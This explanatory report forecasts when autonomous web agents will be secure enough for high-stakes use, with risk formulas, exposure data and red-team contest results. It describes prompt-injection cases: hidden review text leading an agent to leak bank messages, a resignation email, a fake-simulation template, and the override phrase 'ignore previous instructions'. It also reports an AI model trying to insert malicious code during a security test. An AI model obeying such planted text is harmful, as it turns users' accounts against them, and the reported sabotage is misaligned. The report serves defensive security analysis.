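# Forecasting when autonomous web agents will be secure enough for high-stakes deployment

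## What web agents are and how attackers take them over

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and takes actions on them for a user, such as clicking, filling in forms and paying. It combines a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with ordinary software that connects the model to a browser. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. People use them for tasks such as comparing prices and answering email.

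A web agent is most useful when the user is signed in to email, shops and a bank, which is also when an attacker can do the most damage with it. Anyone who can put text on a page the agent reads can try to make it follow their instructions instead of the user's, an attack known as prompt injection. Forecasting when web agents will be secure enough for high-stakes work, such as making payments or handling private records, means estimating when the harm from these attacks will fall to a level people accept for that work.

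### One task, step by step

A typical job for a web agent is to book three nights in a Lisbon hotel for under €150 a night, pay with the card saved on a travel site, and enter the dates in the user's calendar. A University of Washington summary of research by two of its computer scientists describes agents that open tabs to look into routes and restaurants, then make reservations and add events to the user's calendar.

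The user types one request at the start. The browser already holds cookies, small files that show each site that the user has signed in, so the travel site, mailbox and calendar treat the agent's actions as the user's.

From here the agent runs in a loop. The software captures the current page, either as a screenshot or as text listing the page's contents, buttons and fields, and adds it to the model's input, known as the context. According to *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on securing browser agents, the context also includes the system's standing instructions, the user's request and a record of what the agent has seen and done so far. The model then chooses an action, such as typing "Lisbon" into the destination box. The software carries out the action in the browser, and the loop starts again with the updated page. The loop ends when the agent finishes the task, cannot make progress or gives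 up, according to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, put the same loop into symbols. At step t the agent has a history

hₜ = {x, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ}

where x is the user's request, each o is an observation of a page and each a is an action the agent took. The next action is aₜ = A(hₜ), so it depends on the whole history at once. The weakness is already visible here. The user wrote x, but strangers wrote most of what is in the o's, and A takes all of it as one input. After the agent has read forty hotel reviews, the user's single sentence makes up a very small part of that input.

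### Where the attacker's text enters

Suppose an attacker has posted one of those forty reviews and added a line in white letters on a white background. The user would never see the line, but the software may pass it to the model with the rest of the page. In it, the attacker claims that the hotel confirms its rates only after the guest has pasted their latest bank message into the enquiry form. If the model treats this as part of the job, it will next open the mailbox, copy the message, return to the form, paste the message and submit it. These are all ordinary actions that the user's accounts allow. The agent may then book the hotel as asked.

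OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an AI researching a vacation encounters hidden instructions in a review or a comment on a listing. The AI may then recommend the wrong listing or, at worst, give the attacker the user's credit card details. An attack can succeed without disrupting the user's task. When Wang and colleagues attacked shopping agents running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two 2025 models, the attacks aimed at the user worked in roughly half of the runs and mostly left the user's task intact. A user who checked only whether the order had gone through would have missed them.

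A language model can follow instructions planted in a web page because nothing inside it separates orders from material to work on. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions and can label outside content as untrusted. Both measures make an attack less likely to work, but neither fully separates the two kinds of text. Some products lacked even the labels. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security*, an analysis of Comet by a rival browser maker, found that when a user asked for a summary, Comet fed part of the page to its model without distinguishing that text from the user's request.

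The attacker in the hotel example gained the agent's permissions without learning a password or breaking into a server, because the agent acts with the user's authority while the page's author picks the action. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) traces this to an old computer security problem called the confused deputy. In the original case, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a billing file and let its callers name its output file. A caller with no right to touch the billing file got it overwritten by typing its name. Hossen built the equivalent for web agents. A user asks only for a summary of a page about billing exports, and a note on that page mentions an access review that someone has to clear first. The agent follows the link, presses "Approve access" for an outside company's software, and reports the approval to the user as progress.

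The same-origin policy, a browser rule that dates from 1995, prevents a page from one site from reading or changing a page from another. A dubious page in one tab therefore cannot read the bank account open in the next, but an agent with access to both can carry information between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents early in 2026 to see how far that access went. They demonstrated data theft on ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode. The attacker's page embeds another site in a frame. When the user asks for a summary, the agent includes the framed site's content, and an instruction on the page gets it to enter the summary into a form that submits itself to the attacker.

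Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents enough access for the same theft if an injection succeeded. That is a major caveat, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied what a hijacked agent could reach and did not try to develop sophisticated injections. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end attack. Still, the result shows why permissions matter so much. Firefox's AI Mode was the least risky browser in the study and also the least capable, since it passes along only the text of the main page when the user presses a button.

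### The terms that security testers use

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls it direct when the user types in the malicious content, and indirect when the content is in an outside source that the system reads, such as a web page or an email. The poisoned hotel review is an indirect injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take harmful actions. Indirect injection matters most for web agents because users normally don't want to attack their own accounts.

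OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers take up the technique in significant numbers. By July 2026, the security company Zscaler had found sites on the open web with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

Developers try to find such attacks before real attackers do through red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with permission. The results are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker gets what they want. Readers need to know which of these a published figure refers to. If a tester tries 100 attacks on each of 50 pages and exactly one works on each page, the success rate is 1% by attempt but 100% by scenario. Testers must also decide what counts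 as success. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful action, which is a stricter test than whether the model writes that it intends to.

The figure also depends on how hard the attacker tries. A fixed list of known attacks measures resistance to those attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the system or its defences behave. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated adaptive attacker. OpenAI trained a language model to write injections and let it try each draft on a simulation of the target agent. The attacking model received a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revised the draft, and repeated this several times before choosing a final attack. One resulting attack was an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked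 the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

Safeguards are protections that developers add around the model. Some are AI systems that scan incoming pages for suspected injections, and these also make mistakes. Others are fixed limits that text on a page cannot change, such as a logged-out mode in which the agent cannot access the user's accounts. Many products also ask the user to confirm a purchase or an outgoing email, which helps only if the user reads the request before approving it.

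When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since superseded, it published results from its own test of the model's resistance to attack. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks the model encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded against the model with its newest safeguards. Anthropic commented that even a 1% rate represents meaningful risk.

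NIST's glossary of security terms defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after security measures are in place. For a web agent, it helps to think of this as expected harm, which depends on the attack success rate, the exposure rate (the share of tasks in which the agent meets hostile content), and how much the user loses when an attack works. An agent that fails 1.4% of the time under attack could be quite safe for reading restaurant reviews but a poor choice for paying a company's suppliers.

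### What a forecast of a date consists of

A forecast of when agents will be secure enough needs a defined event, a threshold and a probability for each future year.

A forecast needs an event that an observer could later check. "Web agents become secure" is too vague, because two honest people could look at the same agents in 2030 and disagree about whether it had happened. Forecasters decide whether an event happened using written rules called resolution criteria, which here should name the kind of agent, its task, its permissions and who does the measuring. Since attackers keep improving, the criteria should also state how long the result has to last. An agent that passes a test in March may fail it in June, after someone finds a new technique.

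The threshold is the level of residual risk below which people would judge the use acceptable. Changing it can shift the forecast date by years, even if the technology stays the same. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement and trend may still give very different dates because one is thinking of hotel bookings and the other of payroll. Unless they state their thresholds, readers will mistake a disagreement about how much loss to tolerate for one about AI.

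The forecaster expresses uncertainty about timing as a function F(y) = P(T ≤ y), the probability that the event's date T falls by the end of year y. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give 10% by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028, 40% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. Subtracting the previous year's figure gives the probability for a single year, which is 15% for 2029. F can never decrease, because an event that has happened by 2028 has also happened by 2029. It doesn't have to reach 100%, and the remaining 45% here covers later years and the possibility that the event never happens. A forecaster who gave only the median, 2030, would leave out both the 25% chance that the event happens by the end of 2028 and the 45% chance that it happens after 2030 or never.

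The event covers only harm that attackers cause. It excludes harm from an agent's own mistakes, such as booking the wrong week, because better defences against injection would not prevent them. It also excludes misconduct that no attacker prompted. For example, in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project while working on a security exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

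OpenAI and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre both doubt that anyone will ever completely remove the flaw behind prompt injection. Some tests from 2026 nevertheless report almost no successful attacks.

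## How much risk is acceptable in high-stakes use

Whether "almost no successful attacks" is good enough depends on how often agents run into attacks and how much each successful one costs.

### The expected loss from one task

Multiplying three quantities gives the average harm:

expected loss per task = exposure rate × success rate per encounter × loss per success

In symbols, the expected loss is e × s × c. Here e is the exposure rate, s is the probability that an encounter with hostile content ends in a hijack, and c is the average loss from a hijack after any refunds. If someone will tolerate an expected loss of t per task, the highest acceptable success rate is

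s = t / (e × c)

As an illustration, suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices, tolerates an expected loss of $0.05 per task, and loses $5,000 each time the agent is hijacked. It can then accept at most one hijack per 100,000 tasks ($0.05 ÷ $5,000). If attackers target 1 task in 1,000, up to 1% of attacks can succeed without exceeding that limit, but if they target 1 in 10, the maximum falls to 0.01%. An agent that is hijacked in 1% of attacks could therefore be safe enough for a company that deals with a few known suppliers, but 100 times too risky for one that accepts invoices from anyone.

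An expected loss of five cents per task adds up with heavy use. A person who gives the agent 1,000 tasks a year has an expected loss of $50 and about a 1% chance of a hijack. A provider whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day should expect 100 hijacks and $500,000 in losses every day. The same risk per task might therefore be acceptable to the person but intolerable to the provider.

When attacks differ a lot, the exposure rate, success rate and loss should be multiplied separately for each kind of attack and the results added, giving Σ eᵢ × sᵢ × cᵢ. Suppose crude injections appear in 1 task in 1,000, succeed 0.1% of the time and cost $200 when they succeed. They add 0.02 cents to the expected loss per task. Suppose also that 1 task in 100,000 meets an attack written for this company, which succeeds 20% of the time and costs $50,000 when it does. That adds 10 cents, twice the tolerance.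 A forecaster who measured only the crude attacks would miss nearly all of the risk.

Private records have no obvious price, so an organisation may prefer to limit the number of leaks directly. For example, a clinic whose agent handles 20,000 tasks a year might accept one expected leak per decade, which allows 1 hijack in 200,000 tasks. If 1 task in 1,000 meets an attack, at most 0.5% of attacks can succeed.

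### Standards that could set the tolerance

The formula works with any tolerance, and people have to choose one. Other fields have faced the same choice, and their answers differ enormously.

Payment cards are the closest comparison for an agent that spends money. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put worldwide card fraud in 2023 at about 6.6 cents per $100 spent. On a $75 purchase that comes to 5 cents, the tolerance in the example above, which implies the same attack success rates of 1% and 0.01%. On a $450 hotel booking it comes to about 30 cents, which would allow a success rate of nearly 6% at the lower exposure rate. But the 6.6 cents is what remains after banks weigh the cost of fraud against the cost of blocking honest customers, not a level anyone chose as acceptable. Losses from hijacked agents would also come on top of existing fraud, so a bank that tolerated this much from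 agents would double its fraud rate on those purchases.

Companies also let employees read messages from strangers, knowing that some will fall for phishing. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites controlled simulations in which roughly 9% to 20% of people fell for it. A company that required only that an agent be no easier to fool than its staff would accept an attack success rate in that range, whatever the exposure rate. With 1 task in 1,000 under attack and $5,000 at stake, the expected loss would be between 45 cents and $1 per task, or 9 to 20 times the five-cent tolerance.

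That standard is probably too lenient. When an employee clicks a bad link, the attacker usually still has to get past other controls before any money is lost, whereas s counts completed hijacks. An agent can also read far more pages in a day than an employee can. Phishing data might be more useful as a baseline for losses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) stresses the need for baselines of phishing from before and after the release of generative AI. The paper is about criminals who use AI, but a company could apply the same idea to its own agents by recording its fraud losses before it adopts them and limiting the increase.

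British safety law instead requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. For members of the public, the UK's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above roughly 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below roughly 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The principle applies most strongly between these limits. If the payment agent's limits had the same hundredfold gap, a 1% attack success rate would be the most that could be tolerated and 0.01% would be broadly acceptable. Between those rates, whether to reduce the risk further would depend on the cost.

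Suppose attacks on the agent succeed 1% of the time and an extra check would cut that to 0.2%. With 1 task in 1,000 under attack, the check saves an average of 4 cents per task. If "grossly" means three times the benefit, the company must add the check at any price up to 12 cents per task, even though the agent already meets the five-cent limit. As defences get cheaper, the acceptable attack success rate falls, so a forecast built on a fixed 1% may give too early a date.

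Aviation has the strictest numbers. US and European guidance for large aircraft says that each type of failure that would cause a catastrophe should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Serious accidents had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Engineers set the target by taking that tenth as the total allowed rate and dividing it among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures. If one task counts as one flight hour, which is a crude equivalence, and 1 task in 1,000 meets an attack, the target allows at most 0.0001% of attacks to succeed.

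The same guidance allows "major" failures, which reduce safety margins without destroying the aircraft, about once in 100,000 hours. That happens to match the limit for the payment agent. A $5,000 hijack seems closer to a major failure than to a crash, and the billion-hour limit better suits an agent that could bankrupt a company. However, these aviation limits cover parts that break by chance, not failures caused by an attacker who chooses what to attack.

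| Standard | Share of tasks attackers may hijack | Highest success rate if 1 task in 1,000 meets an attack | Highest success rate if 1 task in 10 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, on a $75 purchase | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Employees and phishing | No fixed limit | 9% to 20% | 9% to 20% |
| As low as reasonably practicable | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, depending on costs | 0.01% to 1% | 0.0001% to 0.01% |
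| Aviation, major failure | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Aviation, catastrophic failure | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |

Even at the lower exposure rate, the acceptable success rate ranges from 0.0001% to 20%, a factor of 200,000, and few technical disagreements about web agents are nearly that large.

### Evidence on exposure

The exposure rate is the hardest input to estimate. In one of the first large measurements, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After reviewing the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they found real injections in 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. An agent that opened 50 random pages per task would encounter an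 injection in roughly 1 task in 2,500.

Agents don't open pages at random, and most of these injections were not attempts at theft. Site operators had placed about 81% of them on their own sites. Some wanted to protect their content from AI systems or to detect AI visitors, and the most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Injections in comments and other user posts, which would include the poisoned hotel review, appeared on only 127 pages, or about 1 in 10 million.

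Other features of the study could make its count too low. The archive may underrepresent pages behind a login, where agents do much of their sensitive work. The search would also miss instructions inside images, instructions that a site shows only to AI agents, and many written in languages other than English. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

They also showed 100 of the injections to 13 models that were summarising the pages, and the models complied in 0.2% to 3.9% of runs, depending on the page format. At the 1.1% rate for a snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, an agent that opened 50 random pages per task would follow an injection in about 4 tasks per million. That is below the payment agent's limit of 10 per million, and a summary full of random numbers costs far less than $5,000. But this estimate reflects how often injections appear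 on random pages, and someone who wanted to rob payment agents would put injections on the pages those agents visit.

The background level also seems to be rising. Google scanned several editions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. If agents' exposure rose equally, the acceptable attack success rate would fall to a third of its old value, and an agent that had become only twice as hard to hijack would be further from meeting it. But three months is a short period to project from, and the injections were mostly crude. Google found only a small number that aimed to steal data, and the example it published was a site author's experiment. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, and the payment-seeking pages that Zscaler found by July are consistent with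 that.

For email, the evidence comes mostly from companies that sell protection. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott report that most of the injections the email security company Sublime sees are meant to get a scam past an AI spam filter. In one, the sender pasted text from an Adidas newsletter into the message at font size zero so that the filter might take the message for ordinary marketing. That text contains no instruction, so calling it a prompt injection stretches the usual meaning of the term.

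Bertiger and Wescott put the kind of injection that makes headlines at "less than 1%", but don't say of what. They consider attacks on agents that manage a mailbox mostly proofs of concept, and expect few real ones until such agents become common. Their colleagues Scholten and Filar likewise wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that almost all the injections they were seeing were attempts to fool security tools. If they are right, exposure is low today partly because there are few agents to attack. It should rise as people connect more agents to their inboxes and bank accounts, which is the situation this forecast is about.

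### Confirmed losses and the Binance theft

Researchers have hijacked agents many times, but there is little public evidence of money lost this way. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four attacks that research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. In one, Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail. These attacks were demonstrations, and they provide no estimate of c.

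Surveys give higher numbers, but these are difficult to use. Expert Insights' *AI-Era Threats Spread Beyond Email Into SaaS, Collaboration Apps, and AI Assistants* covers a survey of 1,453 security professionals by Proofpoint, another security vendor. In the survey, 42% said their organisation had experienced an AI-related incident, and about half of that group reported threats in AI assistants or agents. "AI-related incident" is a broad category, and a count of organisations can't be converted into a rate per task.

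The largest recent theft to involve an AI tool was the October 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers posed as the project director and chief executive of a fake company, interviewed an engineer for a job and got him to download a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, they used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and took $6.3 billion. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it.

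The Binance theft bears on c because it shows how much a company can lose when attackers get hold of a tool with broad access, and how much of that loss it may be able to recover. It provides no evidence about e or s, because Binance's published account does not describe a prompt injection and the internal tool was not a web agent reading a stranger's page. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the use of the victim's own AI was the only new element and that no other step needed a model.

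Segal also pointed out that companies may hear about such attacks late, because an employee who suspects that a fake interviewer has infected a work laptop must admit to job hunting to report it. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on a web agent can leave the user's task intact, so the user may never notice it, and the account's records may show only ordinary activity. A company that traces a loss to an injection may also prefer not to disclose it. The small number of confirmed losses is therefore weak evidence that losses are rare.

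### When one attack works on many agents

Some security specialists object to any use of averages, because an attacker can try many versions of an injection, keep the one that works and use it on every agent of the same kind. The software developer Simon Willison has called a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", since the attacker only needs to find an attack in the remaining 1%.

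Two findings from 2026 support the idea that agents fail together. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) describes a technique that gets an agent to act as if it were playing a game with its own rules. The security company LayerX tried it on six AI tools, and all six leaked data. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a weakness shared by the agents in five competing browser products, including Chrome, Edge and Comet. Exploiting it requires a malicious extension in the user's browser, so a web page alone could not do it.

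Flaws shared across agents can concentrate losses without changing their average. Suppose a provider's agents perform 1 million tasks a day, 1,000 of those tasks encounter an attack, and 1% of the attacks hijack the agent, each causing a $5,000 loss. If attacks succeed or fail independently, the provider can expect about 10 hijacks and $50,000 in losses a day, with more than 20 hijacks on fewer than 1 day in 500. Suppose instead that every attack fails on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day someone finds a flaw that makes all 1,000 succeed. The average loss is still $50,000 a day, or five cents a task, but all of it comes from a $5 million loss on one day in 100.

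The attacker will also want to spread an injection that works. If exposure jumps to 1 task in 10 on the bad day, the provider suffers 100,000 hijacks and loses $500 million. Averaged over all 100 days, that is $5 per task. Yet a forecaster who multiplied the average exposure rate (about 1 in 500), the average success rate (1%) and the loss would get only about 10 cents. The error comes from treating exposure and success as unrelated. The average of their product is

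E[e × s] = E[e] × E[s] + Cov(e, s)

where E means the average and the covariance, Cov, is positive when the two tend to be high at the same time. In this example the covariance accounts for about 98% of the risk. Part of the objection, then, is really a complaint about averages that people have calculated badly.

Even if the average loss is calculated correctly, a company that can absorb $50,000 a day may not survive a sudden loss of $500 million. The usual solution is to limit the worst loss as well as the average. If the agents could pay out no more than $200 per task without a separate approval, the same 100,000 hijacks would cost at most $20 million. If the provider could also detect the attack and stop every agent within an hour, and the hijacks were spread evenly over the day, the loss would fall below $1 million. Insurers already plan for storms and earthquakes this way. European Union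 rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, even if their average losses are small.

With limits like these, Willison's "effectively worthless" looks too strong a description of a 99% filter for payments. The filter lowers the average loss, and the cap limits the loss when an attack gets through, provided that text on a web page cannot change the cap. His objection is stronger for private data, because nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis the way a bank can refund a payment. The best available cap there is one on how many records the agent can open.

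Providers don't always build in such limits. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes a service from August 2026 that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a user's account. The service had no built-in loss limit and left users to set their own. A single loss the size of the October theft would equal the total tolerated loss on 126 billion tasks at five cents per task.

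### Who sets the threshold in practice

Developers are the first to decide how much risk is acceptable, when they release an agent and choose its default permissions. Releasing an agent does not mean the developer considers it safe for every use, as Anthropic's comment about the "meaningful risk" of a 1% rate shows. Developers also do not promise to eliminate the risk. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote for Google's security team that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Anyone who ships or uses an agent on that understanding accepts some risk, whether or not they quantify it.

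The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for security among developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers, outside services such as merchants, and users. It notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user grants, and that users differ in skill and risk tolerance. A small business owner may reasonably let an agent pay bills from an account that holds $500, but the owner's bank might refuse to support this because it considers the total risk across all its customers.

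Banks and payment networks have the most direct control over payments because they can decline a transaction even if the developer considers its agent safe. Card networks also monitor merchants with high fraud rates and can penalise them. How much risk each party will accept depends largely on who bears the loss. US rules generally limit a consumer's liability to $50 for an unauthorised debit payment reported within two business days, but it is less clear that a payment counts as unauthorised when the user gave the agent access to the account. If the bank must refund the payment, c is close to zero for the user and $5,000 for the bank, so the bank will want the stricter threshold. Insurers can also discourage risky uses by charging more for them, excluding them or capping payouts.

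Regulators sometimes set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Rules that the European Union adopted in 2017 let a payment provider skip the usual second identity check on an online card payment of up to €500 only if its fraud rate for such payments is at most 0.01% of their value. The limit is 0.06% for payments up to €250 and 0.13% for those up to €100. These limits allow between 5 and 15 cents of expected fraud on a payment at the top of each band. If a regulator applied the same tolerance to payment agents, with a loss of €5,000 per hijack and 1 task in 1,000 under attack, the highest acceptable attack success rate would be between 1% and 3%.

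## What red-team tests of current agents show

Published attack success rates for 2026 models fall both below and above that 1% to 3% range. In a July 2026 browser test, attackers hijacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them, according to the *System Card* (2026), the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic's other published results for Opus 5 range from about 0.2% to more than 90%, depending on the setting, the attacker and the number of tries, so anyone who uses one of these figures in a forecast has to know how the test was run.

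### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company that runs red-teaming contests for cash prizes, has hosted two large public tests of AI agents. The first, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. An automated judge ruled on each attack first, and human experts from government AI institutes could review appeals.

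Those totals imply a success rate of about 3.4%, but Zou and colleagues give an average of 12.7%. They divide successes by user sessions, and one session could presumably contain several attempts. By their measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. When the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct ones. The higher, indirect rates are more relevant to web agents, which mainly face indirect attacks.

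Attackers repeatedly got every model to misbehave in every way they targeted, though Claude models resisted best. Zou and colleagues then ran 4,700 of the better attacks against 19 models to compare them more evenly. A single attack made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks were enough to make most models do so in nearly all scenarios. The models are long out of date, and part of the contest involved users persuading an agent to break its operator's rules, which is a different problem from a stranger hijacking a user's agent.

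The second competition dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts over three weeks on 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and that 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The competition had 41 scenarios, although the final results leave out four from a warm-up round. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and text inside a marketing message tells the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

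To succeed, an attack usually had to pass two checks. A program tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge scored the agent's reply to the user from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it concealed what had happened. The overall success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

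The concealment rule makes these rates too low for some purposes. If an agent sends money to a thief and then tells the user, the attack fails under the contest's rules, but the money may already be gone. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those actions also passed the second judge. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions passed, which implies that it took one in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. Counting all harmful actions narrows the gap between the best and worst models from a factor of 17 to about 8.

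In other ways, the contest was easier for attackers than the real web. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Gray Swan also asked providers to turn off any filters around their models, and most models ran without "thinking", a setting that lets a model reason in writing before it acts. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single exchange with the agent. The bound doesn't cover attacks that build up over several exchanges, which they did not study.

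The figures also partly reflect luck. Gray Swan judged each attack only once, and when it later repeated a sample of the successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the totals, so different participants might have produced different rates. The ranking of models is probably more reliable, because similar numbers of people attacked most of them and the platform hid the models' names.

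The contest's results are more independent than a developer's own tests, though not fully independent. Gray Swan ran the platform and wrote the report, but Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, and each developer received the attacks on its own models.

### A benchmark made from attacks that transfer

After the second contest, Gray Swan took up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, 2,679 in all, and tried them on every model in the contest and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against strong models were far more likely to work on other models than attacks that had succeeded against weak ones. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models, whereas none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which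 tells the agent that it is in a simulation and gives it a fake control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Gray Swan uses this property to build its indirect prompt injection benchmark, a fixed set of attacks that its partners can run on new models. It collects attacks from its contests, removes duplicates and keeps those that worked on many models. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers helped create the benchmark. The version in the July system card for Opus 5 has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It covers coding, software tool use, and computer use, in which the agent views screenshots, clicks and types. The attackers' goals include stealing data and making payments.

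Anthropic stopped reporting a benchmark built from the 2025 contest because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so it could no longer show whether a new model was better than the last.

The results come as success within k attempts, usually for k = 1, 10 and 15. This is the probability that an attacker who tries k attacks on a scenario gets at least one through. A common way to calculate it starts with the n attacks available for a scenario and the number c that work on the model. If the attacker picks k at random without repeating any, the probability is

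1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The tester then averages over scenarios.

A low average attack success rate can hide a task on which the agent is easy to hijack. Suppose a benchmark has 28 scenarios with 40 attacks each, and a model resists all but two attacks, both in the same scenario. In that scenario, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time with one attempt and 62% of the time within 15. Averaged over all 28 scenarios, the rates are 0.2% and 2.2%, close to Opus 5's actual scores of 0.2% and 2.0% in July. A company that used its agent mainly for the vulnerable task would face a much higher risk than the average suggests.

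The same unevenness makes it unreliable to estimate the risk from many attempts by compounding the risk from one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would be over 99%. The actual rate was lower, presumably because attacks almost never worked in some scenarios and worked quickly in others.

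### How the developers compare

In July, the probability that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, 2.6% for its Mythos 5 and 5.9% for its Sonnet 5. The lowest probability for another developer's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. The three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which OpenAI has since replaced, ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%. A single attempt on Sol, the most capable of the three, succeeded 3.1% of the time, compared with 2.0% for 15 attempts on Opus 5.

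Gray Swan then enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other developers' models, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

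Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two versions of the benchmark. Gray Swan had added new attacks, and in the second test some requests to Opus 5 went to an older model, for reasons that also affect the browser results below. On the larger benchmark, the score falls from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. A forecaster who used Opus 5's July score instead would see a fall from 2.0% to 1.0%.

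The comparison between developers is not quite even, because Gray Swan tested Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection but tested the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. If they do, the underlying models are weaker than their scores indicate. Models that contestants have attacked directly also tend to score worse, because some of the attacks were written for them, so Anthropic now reports only models that were not targets in the contests. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means that none of the reported models is tested against attacks written specifically for it.

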